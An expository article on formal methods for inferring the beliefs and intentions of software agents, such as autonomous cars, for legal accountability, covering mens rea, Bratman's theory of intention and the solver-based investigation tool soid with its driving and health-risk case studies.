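# Automated Reasoning about Software Agents' Beliefs and Intentions for Accountability

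## Accountability, states of mind and the tools of automated reasoning

Automated reasoning about the beliefs and intentions of software agents is a field of research that draws on computer science, law and philosophy. A software agent is a program that makes decisions without a person approving each one, such as the driving software of an autonomous car or a system that ranks job applicants. When such a program causes harm, courts and regulators must decide who is accountable and how harshly to judge them, and in much of the law that depends on what the wrongdoer believed and intended. Researchers in the field try to work out what a software agent believed and intended, using logic, probability theory and programs that prove statements automatically.

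The need arises because the same harmful act may be intended, the product of a negligent design or a true accident. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) expects the law to hold manufacturers to a stricter standard when the harm is intended. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) uses a crash at a road junction as its running example. An autonomous car that does not have the right of way registers that another car is signalling a right turn. It drives on, but the other car goes straight ahead and the two collide. The movements of the two cars are consistent with three kinds of software. The software may be reasonable, relying on the signal as many human drivers would. It may be impatient, so that the risk of a crash hardly affects its decisions. Or it may be pathological, causing a collision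 whenever it can do so without a blatant traffic offence, perhaps for insurance fraud.

Lawyers can question a human driver about what the driver saw, expected and wanted. They cannot question a program this way, but they can have engineers translate it into logical formulas and prove what it did in the situation that occurred and what it would do in others. It would be better to prove the software safe before it is used on the road, but no general procedure can verify every program, verification often takes too much computation even where it is possible, and people disagree about what correct behaviour would be. Some of the investigation therefore has to happen after harm has occurred.

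### Accountability, responsibility, causation and explanation

Scholars use the word "accountability" loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of the term for computer scientists, cites a review that found 113 distinct conceptions in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations alone. The survey still finds a common core, which is a relationship in which someone must explain an action to others, who may judge it and impose consequences. This usually happens in three phases. The person called to account gives information, the two sides debate it, and a judgment follows. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct to the assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence, and those who failed could face a trial that ended in exile or death. Today the consequences are usually milder, such as compensation,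 correction of the error and changes to stop it from happening again.

Responsibility is the link between an agent and an outcome that justifies praise, blame or liability. (In everyday speech it also means a duty taken on in advance, such as a robot's task of delivering supplies.) One party can be responsible for an outcome while another is held to account for it. In *Accountable Software Systems*, the report of a 2023 research seminar, Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues give the example of a child who knocks over a precious vase. People do not usually call the child to account, but they may well call the parents to account. The parents' counterpart for software is the controller, the person or organisation that builds, owns or deploys the agent. One group at the seminar objected to the phrase "accountable systems", arguing that nobody can hold a system to account. Cranefield and Oren, by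 contrast, want software agents that can themselves give accounts, demand them from others and change their plans as a result.

Causation is a weaker notion than either. In the simplest case, an action causes a harm if the harm follows the action and would not have occurred without it. Cranefield and Oren cite an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which two people meet and later marry because a bus passenger did not take the empty seat between them. Dubnick calls the passenger responsible for the marriage, though nobody will ask the passenger to account for it. In the stricter vocabulary, the passenger only helped to cause it. The reasonable, impatient and pathological cars all caused the same crash in the same way, so the causal history of the collision cannot distinguish them.

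Finally, accountability requires explanation, but explanation alone does not provide it. Denis Merigoux, a computer scientist who studied the French agency that pays housing benefits, told the 2023 seminar that French law obliges the agency to publish its source code and a summary of the algorithm. He reported that the code was unreadable COBOL from 1995 and that the agency had condensed about 300 pages into a two-page summary. The law also entitles people to a legible explanation of each individual decision, but Merigoux's team found no government system that supplied one. Claimants therefore have plenty of information but no means of contesting the result. Even a perfect explanation would not settle who may demand it, who judges it or what happens next.

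### Mens rea

Judges and legislators have long graded wrongs by the wrongdoer's state of mind. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". Lawyers call the state of mind that an offence requires *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal law, defines four levels of it. The definitions below concern the result of an action, and the examples all involve human drivers.

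| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | It is the person's conscious object to cause the result | A driver steers into a rival in order to injure him |
| Knowingly | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A driver forces a lorry through a dense crowd, wanting only to get past |
| Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A driver overtakes although she can see that fog hides the oncoming lane |
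| Negligently | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | A driver gives no thought to brakes that have been grinding for weeks |

For recklessness and negligence, the lapse must also be a gross departure from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done. Proof of a more culpable state of mind satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so where an offence requires only recklessness, proof of knowledge or purpose is enough. Some minor offences require no mens rea.

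The Code defines purpose, knowledge and recklessness by what a person is conscious or aware of, and few of the researchers discussed here would want to assert that a driving program is conscious of anything. Negligence is different because it is a failure to notice. The Code also limits the "actor" who can commit an offence to a natural person or, where relevant, a corporation or association, which excludes software. Under such a statute, nobody can be convicted solely on a finding that a car behaved "purposely"; the finding can only serve as evidence in a case against the controller. Judson and colleagues accept this and assume that controllers answer for their programs much as employers answer for human agents acting on their behalf. They leave open the harder question of what a court should do if a programming fault produces behaviour that looks intentional while every document in the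 company's files indicates an innocent aim.

### Intention, foresight and function

Looking for intentions in a program requires some view of what an intention is, and much of the technical work goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued that an intention is typically part of a plan. People settle in advance on what they will do, and these plans then guide their later conduct and let them coordinate with one another. He argued that planning was missing from the analysis many philosophers had given, in which an intention is a combination of a desire and a belief. On that analysis, I intend to start the car if I want it to run and believe that turning the key will make it run. But an intention brings a commitment that a desire does not, and it has to meet a stricter standard of consistency. I can rationally want to play basketball today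 and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that there is no time for both, but I cannot rationally intend to do both. Bratman (1987) developed this into a full theory, in which intentions belong to partial plans that people fill in as they go.

Bratman also showed that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. Suppose a skilled player plays two video games at once, one with each hand. Hitting the target in either game earns a reward, but the player knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. The player tries for both and hits the first. It seems right to say that the player hit it intentionally, having wanted to hit it, aimed at it and succeeded by skill. But if the player intended to hit the first target, the player must equally have intended to hit the second, and would then have held two intentions while knowing that they could not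 both succeed. Yet trying for both was a sensible way to get the reward. Bratman concludes that the player intended neither hit, but something weaker, such as to try for each. An observer who infers a plan from skilful, goal-directed behaviour can therefore go wrong, because the behaviour may be aimed at an outcome that was no part of the plan.

Lawyers and philosophers also separate what an agent intends from what the agent merely foresees. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes Bratman on a standard pair of cases. Terror Bomber bombs a school, killing children as a means of weakening the enemy. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the same children will die. Both foresee and cause the deaths, but only Terror Bomber intends them. For Strategic Bomber they are a side effect, which is an outcome that an agent brings about, perhaps foreseeing it, without aiming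 at it as an end or a means. The chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* gives a practical test for the difference. If an intended effect fails to occur, the action has at least partly failed, whereas the absence of a side effect makes no difference to its success. Strategic Bomber's mission would succeed just as well if the school turned out to be empty.

Ordinary language does not follow this line exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) takes a case from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man paid to pump water into the cistern of a house discovers that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He does not intend to poison the people inside but, according to the entry, he poisons them intentionally. The Model Penal Code equates "intentionally" with "purposely", so under the Code he poisons them knowingly but not intentionally. Anyone who defines intention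 formally therefore has to state which usage the definition is meant to capture, or two teams can reach opposite verdicts on the same program and both be right under their own definitions.

Most researchers avoid the problem of consciousness by reading mental terms functionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that what makes something a belief or an intention is the role it plays in its system, whatever the system is made of. Judson and colleagues borrow the idea for a more modest purpose. They observe that courts cannot replay a person's thoughts. A court finds that a person acted purposely if the facts show conduct consistent with purpose, and an investigator can reach the same kind of finding about a program. The investigator ascribes a functional intention to the program because its behaviour fits that purpose, without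 making any claim about consciousness. This is weaker than philosophical functionalism, because a functionalist would want to know how the program's internal states interact, while for Judson and colleagues the internal process matters only insofar as it affects how well an investigator can question the program.

### Solvers, symbolic execution and model checking

The technical methods use a few standard tools of computer science. A toy version of the driving program from the junction can show how they work. Its two inputs are the other car's turn signal and the number of seconds until that car arrives.

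```
if signal == RIGHT:  go
elif gap > 4:        go
else:                stop
```

Testing means running the program on particular inputs, such as a right signal and a gap of three seconds. Symbolic execution means running it on unknowns. Call them *s* for the signal and *g* for the gap. At the first line the value of *s* is open, so the tool follows both branches and writes down the condition for each. It does the same at the second line. At the end it has a complete list of the paths through the program:

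- *s* = RIGHT: the car goes.
- *s* ≠ RIGHT and *g* > 4: the car goes.
- *s* ≠ RIGHT and *g* ≤ 4: the car stops.

Joined by "or", the three lines form one logical formula that covers everything the program can do.

The next step uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a formula over numbers, bits and similar data can be true, and gives an example if it can. Suppose the car's log shows that it went with a right signal and a gap of three seconds, and an investigator wants to know whether it might also have gone under some other signal. She adds *s* ≠ RIGHT, *g* = 3 and "the car goes" to the formula. No path satisfies all of these conditions, so the solver reports that the formula cannot be true. This proves that the car would have stopped under every other signal with that gap, which is a stronger result than any number of tests could give. It also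 counts against the impatient reading, since an impatient car would have gone whatever the signal.

If the gap can instead vary between two and six seconds, the solver finds a solution, such as no signal and a gap of five seconds. So the car *might* have gone without the right signal, and this solution is a counterexample to the claim that it *would* always have stopped. Both claims answer counterfactual queries, which are questions about what an agent might or would have done had its inputs been different. The solver handles a "might" query by looking for one example and a "would" query by looking for one exception.

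Real programs are harder to analyse because each branch can double the number of paths, and a loop can add paths without limit. Symbolic execution tools keep the number down by calling the solver at every branch to discard impossible paths, and an investigator can narrow the search further by fixing the inputs that are not in dispute. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues built *soid*, a tool for lawyers and regulators, along these lines.

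The toy program contains no description of the other car or the road, so however many queries the investigator runs, it can show the decision to go but not how likely a crash is. Working that out requires a model of the surroundings. Model checking automatically examines all behaviours of such a model to see whether a stated property holds, for instance that two cars are never in the junction at once. Where chance plays a part, probabilistic model checking calculates the exact probability that the property holds.

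The usual model for agents under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. In a small MDP for the junction, the car starts in a state where the other car is near. If it goes, it crashes with a probability of 20 per cent and otherwise gets across. If it waits, then with a probability of 90 per cent the other car has left by the next moment, and otherwise nothing has changed. Once the other car has left, going carries a 1 per cent risk of a crash with something else. (The figures are invented.)

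A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes in each state, and only three kinds matter here. If the car goes at once, it crashes 20 per cent of the time. If it waits for the other car to leave, which happens sooner or later, and then goes, it crashes 1 per cent of the time. If it waits for ever, it never crashes but never arrives. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude unreasonably slow cars from such comparisons because they set an unfair standard. Among the remaining policies, the model checker finds that the crash probability ranges from 1 to 20 per cent, and an investigator can see where the actual car falls in that range. The model checker gives more information than a solver working on the code alone, but unlike the solver, it needs somebody to write down the states and estimate the probabilities, and the other side in a lawsuit can dispute every one of them.

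### Where the research programmes came from

The oldest line of work began in symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit rules and facts. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned Bratman's account of what intentions do into a formal specification for artificial agents, including the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Other researchers built agents that store explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, known as BDI agents. Cano Córdoba and colleagues remark that it is easy to determine what such an agent intends, because its intentions can be read in the code. This is not possible with a driving policy that a machine learned over millions of trials, because no line of its code states its intentions.

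The European Research Council funded REINS, a project on responsible intelligent systems at Utrecht University, in its 2013 round of grants. According to CORDIS, the European Union's register of research projects, the aim was to automate checks of responsibility, liability and risk, given a model of the system, its environment and the relevant law.

The US National Science Foundation took a different starting point in its *Designing Accountable Software Systems (DASS)* programme, which had application deadlines in January 2022 and January 2023. It required every team to include an expert in software design and an expert in law or a social science, and expected to make about ten awards from a budget of $7.5 million. Its call for proposals defined accountability as an obligation to comply with law, regulation or public policy, and accountable software as software that complies. This differs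 greatly from the relationship that Cranefield and Oren describe, because a program can comply with every rule without anyone having to explain its behaviour, and a company can answer fully for a program that broke the law. The definition suits engineers, who can check a program against a rule before they release it, but it offers little help with the junction crash, where the program plainly broke the rules and the dispute is about why.

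Ruzica Piskac, a Yale computer scientist who co-wrote the junction study, focused on the question of why in a Cambridge talk, *Accountable AI-based Software in Complex Sociotechnical Context* (Piskac, 2022). Piskac pointed out that harm can occur even when every agent acts correctly by its own model of the world, and proposed using formal reasoning to ensure that software faithfully records the machine analogues of beliefs, desires and intentions.

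In October 2023 Piskac, Bettina Könighofer of Graz University of Technology, Joshua Kroll and Michael Veale organised a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Dagstuhl's *Accountable Software Systems* (2023) lists 31 participants, from formal methods, law, philosophy and policy studies, and three themes: the opportunities and limits of formal tools in their social context, the role of computing infrastructure in accountability, and new languages and models for specifying accountability. The participants did not agree on a definition of accountability. One group questioned the common practice in computer science of treating it as conformity with a specification, and another framed it as more an organisational problem than a technical one. At the end, the participants wrote down open questions, including "Can and should software have autonomous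 intention?"

Judson, Piskac and their co-authors hold that investigators should use a solver to question the program's own code, much as lawyers question a witness. Cano Córdoba and colleagues, and more recently the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), compare an agent's policy with the best and worst policies for bringing about the harm, and count closeness to the best as evidence of intention if the agent had enough influence on the outcome. Builders of BDI agents would rather have engineers write software whose beliefs and intentions an investigator can read and a model checker can verify. Causal modelers define intention and blame through equations for what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. Logicians, including the REINS group, express knowledge, choice and degrees of culpability in formal languages and derive verdicts by proof. The view opposed to all of these is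 that accountability does not need a machine's state of mind, because the law can judge the controller's conduct or the product's safety. The lawyer Rüdiger Wilhelmi told the Dagstuhl seminar that existing product liability law might cover AI with minor changes.

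## Questioning a program with a solver

Judson and colleagues, including Ruzica Piskac and the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, model their questioning of a program's code on the courtroom. They consider the solver's proofs better than testimony in one respect, because "while the human can lie, the car cannot".

The reasonable car and the pathological car from the junction crash make the same move, and the same verbal explanation fits both, that going straight would probably not cause a crash and so would bring the car closer to its goal. They differ in what they would have done if the other car had signalled something else or had not yet reached the junction. The investigator collects proven answers to such questions and infers a functional intention that fits them. Judson and colleagues hope to distinguish between accidents, honest design failures and malicious design.

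A finding of this kind concerns the program's behaviour, so the standards a company set for itself beforehand have little bearing on it. The group thinks these standards matter mainly because they give the company some confidence that no investigator will later find that its program acted as if it meant harm. The group leaves the consequences of a finding to lawmakers. One open question is whether apparent intent in both the program and its controller should be judged more harshly than apparent intent in only one.

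### Who does what

In the group's tool, soid (short for "SMT-based Oracle for Investigating Decisions"), the solver only answers a human investigator's questions. The investigator, probably a lawyer or regulator helped by engineers, finds the critical moment in the program's log, chooses the questions, decides when to stop and judges how culpable the behaviour was. The controller has to hand over the program and its log, but nobody has to write down what correct behaviour would have been.

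Judson and colleagues deliberately limited the automation. They wanted investigators to need no technical knowledge beyond what the program's inputs and outputs mean, and to be able to frame each question based on earlier answers. They also wanted the tool to answer the question asked, "no more and no less".

Judson and colleagues' 2024 paper on the tool describes a web interface for people who cannot write code. The user moves a slider to the critical moment of a simulated crash and uses menus to change the circumstances, such as the other car's turn signal. The user then asks whether the car "might" or "would" have moved or stopped. If the solver finds a concrete scenario that settles the question, the interface shows it.

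### From the log to a formula

soid divides a program's variables into three groups. Environment inputs come from outside, such as the other car's turn signal. State inputs are what the program has carried over from earlier steps. Decision variables record what it chose, such as whether to move.

The toy program from the introduction is enough to show the method. It goes if the other car signals right or is more than four seconds away, and otherwise it stops. Suppose the log shows a right signal and a gap of three seconds. The investigator begins by writing these inputs as equations joined by "and":

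```
φ:   signal = RIGHT  and  gap = 3
```

To ask about other circumstances, she changes the formula. She can replace one value with another, such as a gap of five seconds for a gap of three. She can also relax a value, which means letting it vary over a set or range. This defines a whole family of counterfactual scenarios at once:

```
φ′:  signal = RIGHT, LEFT or NONE  and  gap = 3
```

The family still contains the case that actually happened, so she has to exclude it by adding "not F", where F stands for the exact inputs in the log. Otherwise, the solver could return a case she already knows about. For example, if she asked whether the car would have stopped under every signal in the family, the solver would give the logged right signal as an exception. With the logged case excluded, there are no exceptions.

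soid then runs symbolic execution on the program, with φ′ as a starting condition, to obtain the program's decision logic. Judson and colleagues write it Π. It lists the possible paths, each with its condition and the decision it leads to:

```
Π:   (signal = RIGHT and move = 1)  or  (signal ≠ RIGHT and move = 0)
```

The toy program has three paths, but one requires a gap of more than four seconds. Since φ′ fixes the gap at three, the tool drops that path. The main advantage of investigating after the event is that the question limits how much of the program the tool has to analyse. An engineer who wants to prove a program safe in advance has to consider everything that might happen to it.

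### Factual, "would" and "might" queries

The last part is a behaviour β, a condition on the decision variables such as "move = 0". soid combines the parts in one of three ways. In the table, ∧ stands for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then".

| Query | Question | Formula | The answer is yes if the formula is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Did the program do β? | (φ ∧ Π) → β | true for all values |
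| Would | Would it have done β in every scenario of the family? | (φ′ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β | true for all values |
| Might | Would it have done β in at least one scenario of the family? | φ′ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ β | true for some values |

Judson and colleagues write the last formula in a longer but equivalent form. The distinction between "would" and "might" comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 book *Counterfactuals* analysed both kinds of statement. The solver looks for an exception to a "would" claim by searching for values that make the claim's formula false.

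A factual query is useful even when everyone can see that the car moved, because it establishes that the program decided to move and that the movement did not result from, say, a brake failure. It also gives later findings a confirmed starting point.

The group proved that each formula has the required property exactly when the corresponding claim about the program's runs is true. The proof assumes that symbolic execution has found every path the program can take up to a time limit. If the tool missed a path containing the only exception to a "would" claim, the solver would confirm the false claim.

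### Which counterfactuals the method admits

Judson and colleagues define a counterfactual as two runs of the program, the logged one and an imagined one, and the moment when they diverge. They call this moment the keyframe and write it *t*\*. They accept a counterfactual only if it meets two conditions.

One condition is that the imagined run must be identical to the logged one at every step before *t*\*. At *t*\*, the investigator may change the inputs as she likes, even to a situation that could not have developed from the step before. She can place the other car outside the junction without explaining how it got there, so nobody has to work out what would have followed from an earlier change.

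Under the other condition, every environment input keeps its value after *t*\* while the program works out its decision, though the program's own state may change. For example, the other car stays where it is and no pedestrian steps into the road. The query therefore concerns what the program would have decided to try, not what would have happened as a result. The group prefers this because results also depend on other drivers and on luck, so they are weaker evidence of the purpose of a decision.

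Because of the second condition, soid needs no model of the environment. Such a model describes how the inputs change after the program acts, and here they do not change, so the code and the log are enough. The other side in a lawsuit therefore has no estimated probabilities to dispute, but an investigator must use other means to find out whether the car ran a substantial risk or whether waiting would have prevented the crash.

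The investigator must use her own judgment on two matters. An imagined situation might send the program into an endless loop, so she sets a time limit for a reasonable decision, and the program is answerable if it exceeds that limit. She also has to keep her scenarios close enough to the real events to be relevant. Theories of counterfactuals in Lewis's tradition require this closeness. The group considered measuring it but concluded that a good measure would be extremely hard to define for large programs in complicated surroundings.

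*CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of causal reasoning for AI driving models, shows a problem with asking about a single moment, because some causes act earlier. If a car has just passed a green light, changing the light to red now does not affect what the car does, and a careless investigator would conclude that the light had been irrelevant. The right question is whether the car would have entered the junction had the light been red two seconds earlier. soid can partly handle this. The investigator may move *t*\* back by two seconds, because the first condition protects only what came before the moment she chooses. But the surroundings then stay frozen from that earlier moment on. The solver proves what the program would have decided at that moment, and the investigator has to work out by other means how the car would have got from there to the crash.

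### The CLEAR loop

The group calls the procedure a CLEAR loop, short for "counterfactual-guided logic exploration and abstraction refinement". It begins with the log and an empty set of facts. In each round, the investigator chooses a moment, a scenario or family of scenarios, a behaviour and a type of query. soid then runs the symbolic execution, builds the formula and calls the solver.

Every answer, positive or negative, adds to the set of facts. If a "would" claim holds, the investigator learns a general statement about the entire family. If it fails, she gets a scenario in which the program would have acted differently. A "might" query yields a scenario if it succeeds and a general statement if it fails. The investigator might first confirm that the car chose to enter the junction, then ask whether it might have stayed put had the other car been somewhat further forward or back. If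 the solver finds such a position, she can use its details in her next question. She ends the loop when she thinks she understands the program well enough to judge it.

The name alludes to counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a standard technique for verifying programs. CEGAR starts with a property to prove, such as "the two cars are never in the junction together". Checking the full program may take too long, so the tool checks a simplified version that permits everything the real program can do and some things it cannot. If the simplified version has the property, so does the program. If the tool finds a violation, it tests whether the real program could produce it. If so, the property is false. Otherwise the simplification was too crude, so the tool adds only the detail needed to rule out that violation and checks again.

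Judson and colleagues suggest viewing an investigation in the same way. The investigator starts out knowing nothing about the program, so for all she knows it could do anything. Each query refines her picture by revealing some of the states the program can reach and the steps between them. The main difference is that CEGAR runs automatically, because the property determines both what is relevant and when to stop. An accident investigation has no such property. If the parties could agree on a formula for acceptable driving, much of the dispute would be over. A person therefore has to judge what is relevant, and soid so far makes no practical use of the analogy. The group hopes that CEGAR methods could one day identify states that recur across many queries and suggest a revealing next question.

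### Three cars that make the same move

To test the method, the group built the junction crash in a driving simulator and trained three cars with Q-learning, in which a program estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will bring in each situation. All three cars ran the same C code and differed only in the decision model they had learned.

The researchers knew each car's purpose in advance because they had chosen its rewards. The standard car lost heavily for crashing and gained from speed, and it could go without the right of way as long as that was safe. The impatient car gained 2,000 points for finishing its journey and lost nothing for a collision. The pathological car gained 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing. It also gained a little for standing still at the entrance to an empty junction while another car waited to enter. The researchers had in effect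 trained it to lure other cars into its path. soid had access only to the code and the logs, not to the rewards or the simulator.

The investigator planned to ask two counterfactual questions. The first was whether a different turn signal could have led the car to stay where it was. The second was whether the car would have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn. The group expected the answers to be yes and no for the standard car, no and no for the impatient car, and no and yes for the pathological car, because it would be waiting for its victim.

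The second query the group actually ran keeps the signal open and also lets the other car's position vary over a range around its logged value.

| Car | Did it decide to move? | Might it have stayed put under another signal? | Might it have stayed put with the signal and position both open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impatient | Yes | No | No |
| Pathological | Yes | No | Yes |
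| Time per query | about 4 seconds | about 8 seconds | 139 to 280 seconds |
| Paths through the program | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The three rows differ, so the answers distinguish the cars. The standard car's second "yes" adds nothing to its first, because the wider family includes every scenario in the narrower one. The pathological car's "yes" is more informative because changing the signal alone could not have stopped that car, so the solver must have found a scenario in which the other car was somewhere else.

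The pathological car's two answers in the table do not establish an intention to crash. The group knew that it had exactly three cars and chose questions to separate them, while a real investigator has one car and no list of candidates. A fourth car might ignore turn signals, because its designers thought them unreliable, but stop whenever another car is dangerously close. It too could have driven on in the logged situation, and it would produce the same "no" and "yes" as the pathological car. The method allows the investigator to rule this car out, but only by looking at the position in which the car stopped and asking further questions, such as whether it also waits when it has a clear road and another car is about to enter.

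The 2024 paper calls the impatient car "reckless", but the solver's result doesn't establish recklessness under the Model Penal Code, which requires consciously disregarding a risk. The solver proved that neither the signal nor the position of the other car would have changed the impatient car's decision. This would be true both of a program that weighs the danger and ignores it and of one that never represents the danger, which in a human driver would be closer to negligence. Judson and colleagues add that even reckless driving may be justified, because in an emergency, crossing the junction slowly can do more harm than a minor collision.

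The same paper includes two other cars, one programmed by hand to behave ideally and one trained to drive defensively. The defensive car does not crash in this scenario, so there is no harm to investigate.

Counterfactual questions may also help to divide responsibility among several programs. Judson and colleagues describe another crash, in which a truck hides a pedestrian from an autonomous car. The computer managing the junction misclassifies the pedestrian as a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car's sensors then identify the pedestrian correctly, but too late. The investigator asks whether the warning led the car to brake, and whether a correct warning would have led it to brake harder. If both answers are yes, much of the blame falls on the junction's computer, because the car braked as if for a cyclist, who would have cleared its path sooner. If both are no, the warning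 made little difference and the car is at fault. The group connects such questions with Bratman's account of intention as commitment, in which an agent reconsiders an intention only when its aim becomes unattainable or self-defeating. Learning which changes would make a program reconsider can therefore reveal what it intends.

### How long the answers took

Eight seconds is fast enough for an investigator to ask one question after another. The position queries took much longer because the position is a floating-point number, the format computers use for decimals, and the solver had to consider every value in the range. Most of the extra time went into symbolic execution. Learned programs consist largely of calculations with such numbers, and the group acknowledges that the time required may be a significant limitation in practice.

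Irrelevant detail added less time. When the researchers added a third car standing outside the junction, the number of paths stayed at three and the time roughly doubled to about 16 seconds.

The group also asked each question in two equivalent forms, such as "would the car always have moved?" and "might it ever have stayed put?" In ordinary verification, a proof about all cases tends to take far more computation than a search for one example, but Judson and colleagues report that the two forms took nearly identical time. That holds for the signal queries but not for the position queries. With the pathological car, the "would" form took 166 seconds and the "might" form 280, while with the impatient car they took 220 and 139. There is no sign in these figures that proofs about all cases are systematically harder at this scale.

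### A unit error in a health-risk program

In the second case study, which involves no crash or suspected malice, the researchers trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests ending in a classification, to predict diabetes risk from a standard set of medical records. They put it inside a C program that first calculates the patient's body mass index, or BMI, by dividing weight by the square of height. The calculation requires kilograms and metres, but the program receives pounds and inches.

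For a patient who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall (the height is invented), the correct BMI is about 36, but the program computes 0.05. The decision tree applies its tests correctly to this figure and classifies the patient as low risk.

Judson and colleagues chose the example to show the benefit of analysing the code as it runs. Many methods for explaining automated decisions examine only the learned model and look for a small change in its input that would have changed its output. They would find nothing wrong with the tree alone, because the fault lies in the program around it. soid analyses everything from the raw input to the final classification. It confirmed in 0.8 seconds that the program had classified the patient as low risk. The investigator then removed all limits on weight and asked whether any weight would have led to a high-risk classification. soid found in four seconds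 that at least one would have.

The group concludes that the weight input was a cause of the classification and that the missing conversion contributed to the error. The query alone proves only the first conclusion, since a program with the right units would also classify some weights as high risk. But the scenario the solver returns with a "yes" could reveal the missing conversion. If the tree's threshold were a BMI of 30, a patient 70 inches tall would have to weigh 147,000 pounds to cross it, which would lead anyone who saw the number to check the units.

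### What the proofs depend on

A proof about how a program behaves on given inputs is only as reliable as the evidence that the program was running with those inputs when the harm occurred. Judson and colleagues assume that both the log and the code are genuine, but the company that supplies the code could give investigators an edited log or a version of the program that behaves better than the one that ran. Carmakers have done something similar with "defeat devices", software that recognised an emissions test and made the engine run more cleanly during it.

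Secure logging protocols offer a partial remedy by making records hard to alter unnoticed. Verifiable computation offers another by letting a machine attach to its output a mathematical proof that a particular program produced it. Such proofs can also be zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing else about the program. The group notes that its factual queries translate naturally into zero-knowledge proofs, so a company might one day show how its software decided without disclosing trade secrets. soid includes none of these tools, and a court would have to require manufacturers to install them before any accident.

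soid also assumes that a program is deterministic, so that the same inputs and internal state always lead to the same decision. If a program makes some choices at random, "would it have stopped?" may have no yes-or-no answer, only a probability. Researchers are developing symbolic execution for randomised programs, and the group expects that this could extend the tool.

Deep neural networks are a more serious gap, because many current agents depend on them. The group proposes to use existing neural network verifiers, which prove properties of trained networks, but it had not done so by 2024, and its tool paper lists this as future work. Support for programming languages is less of an obstacle. The built-in engine handles C and some C++ programs, and engineers can connect other symbolic execution engines, which exist for Java, JavaScript and compiled code.

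No later version of soid has closed these gaps. Judson's list of publications, which runs to 2025, includes no further paper on the tool.

### Who thinks of the questions

Even with genuine logs and a suitable program, the result depends on the questions the investigator asks. The solver's answers cover every scenario in the family that the investigator defines, but none outside it. An investigator who had asked only about turn signals would have mistaken the pathological car for an impatient one. A real program may have hundreds of inputs, and investigators may not think to vary the one that reveals its purpose.

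Courts have the same problem with human witnesses and deal with it partly by letting both sides ask questions. Both sides could question a program with soid, too. The controller's lawyers could use it to look for scenarios that contradict the accusation, and Judson and colleagues compare the counterexamples it returns to the help a defendant gives in their own defence. This arrangement assumes that the victim's side has comparable access to the code and to people who understand it.

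*The Case for Negative Data* (2025) describes a system that tries to take some of the burden off the investigator by suggesting its own "what if" questions. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, proposes alternative actions for a driving situation, retrieves records of similar situations and crashes, and judges the alternatives by how those turned out. Lawyers may find this reliance on precedent familiar. On a set of real driving scenes, access to precedents raised the share of preferable actions that the model recognised from 24 to 53 per cent, so it still missed almost half. Its answers are also only estimates of what a car should have done. An inquiry into intention needs evidence of what the particular program would have done, which soid proves.

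*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) also uses a solver, in a system that checks official explanations of benefit decisions against the law. The system translates the legal rules, the decision and the agency's stated reasons into logic, and an SMT solver determines whether they can all be true together. If they cannot, the system identifies a minimal set of conflicting rules and traces them to the provisions they came from. A claimant would then know exactly which requirement the explanation fails to meet, information that the French housing-benefit claimants in Merigoux's account lacked. The question is also fixed in advance, so nobody needs to think of the right counterfactual. However, a failed check shows only that the stated reasons cannot justify the decision, which may still be correct. Even if the check succeeds, the program may not have decided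 for those reasons, and soid was built to investigate whether it did.

*Towards Responsible AI*, the 2025 thesis of Filip Cano Córdoba, who worked on both projects, is the work closest to soid. As in soid, experts pose counterfactual questions about an accident, such as whether it would have mattered if the car had driven more slowly, the pedestrian had been visible earlier or the road had been in a different condition. Because this takes a lot of expert effort, the thesis adds two methods that generate the scenarios automatically, one of them with hardly any human involvement. Both the experts' questions and the generated ones become runs of a Markov decision process. This makes it possible to examine what would have happened after the decision as well as what the car would have decided, but it requires a model of the surroundings, which soid does not need.

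## Measuring intention against the best and worst possible behaviour

soid cannot calculate how likely a crash was, or how likely it would have been had the car driven differently. Cano Córdoba and colleagues, most of whom also worked on soid, base their test of intention on these probabilities. In their view, an agent shows evidence of intending an event if it could influence whether the event happened and acted almost as well as possible to bring it about.

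The method represents the event as a set of states in a Markov decision process, such as all the states in which a car has hit a pedestrian. This follows the literature on BDI agents, which treats an intention as a set of states that the agent has committed to reach. If agents knew their surroundings perfectly and always planned perfectly, an agent would show evidence of intending the event only if no other policy made the event more likely.

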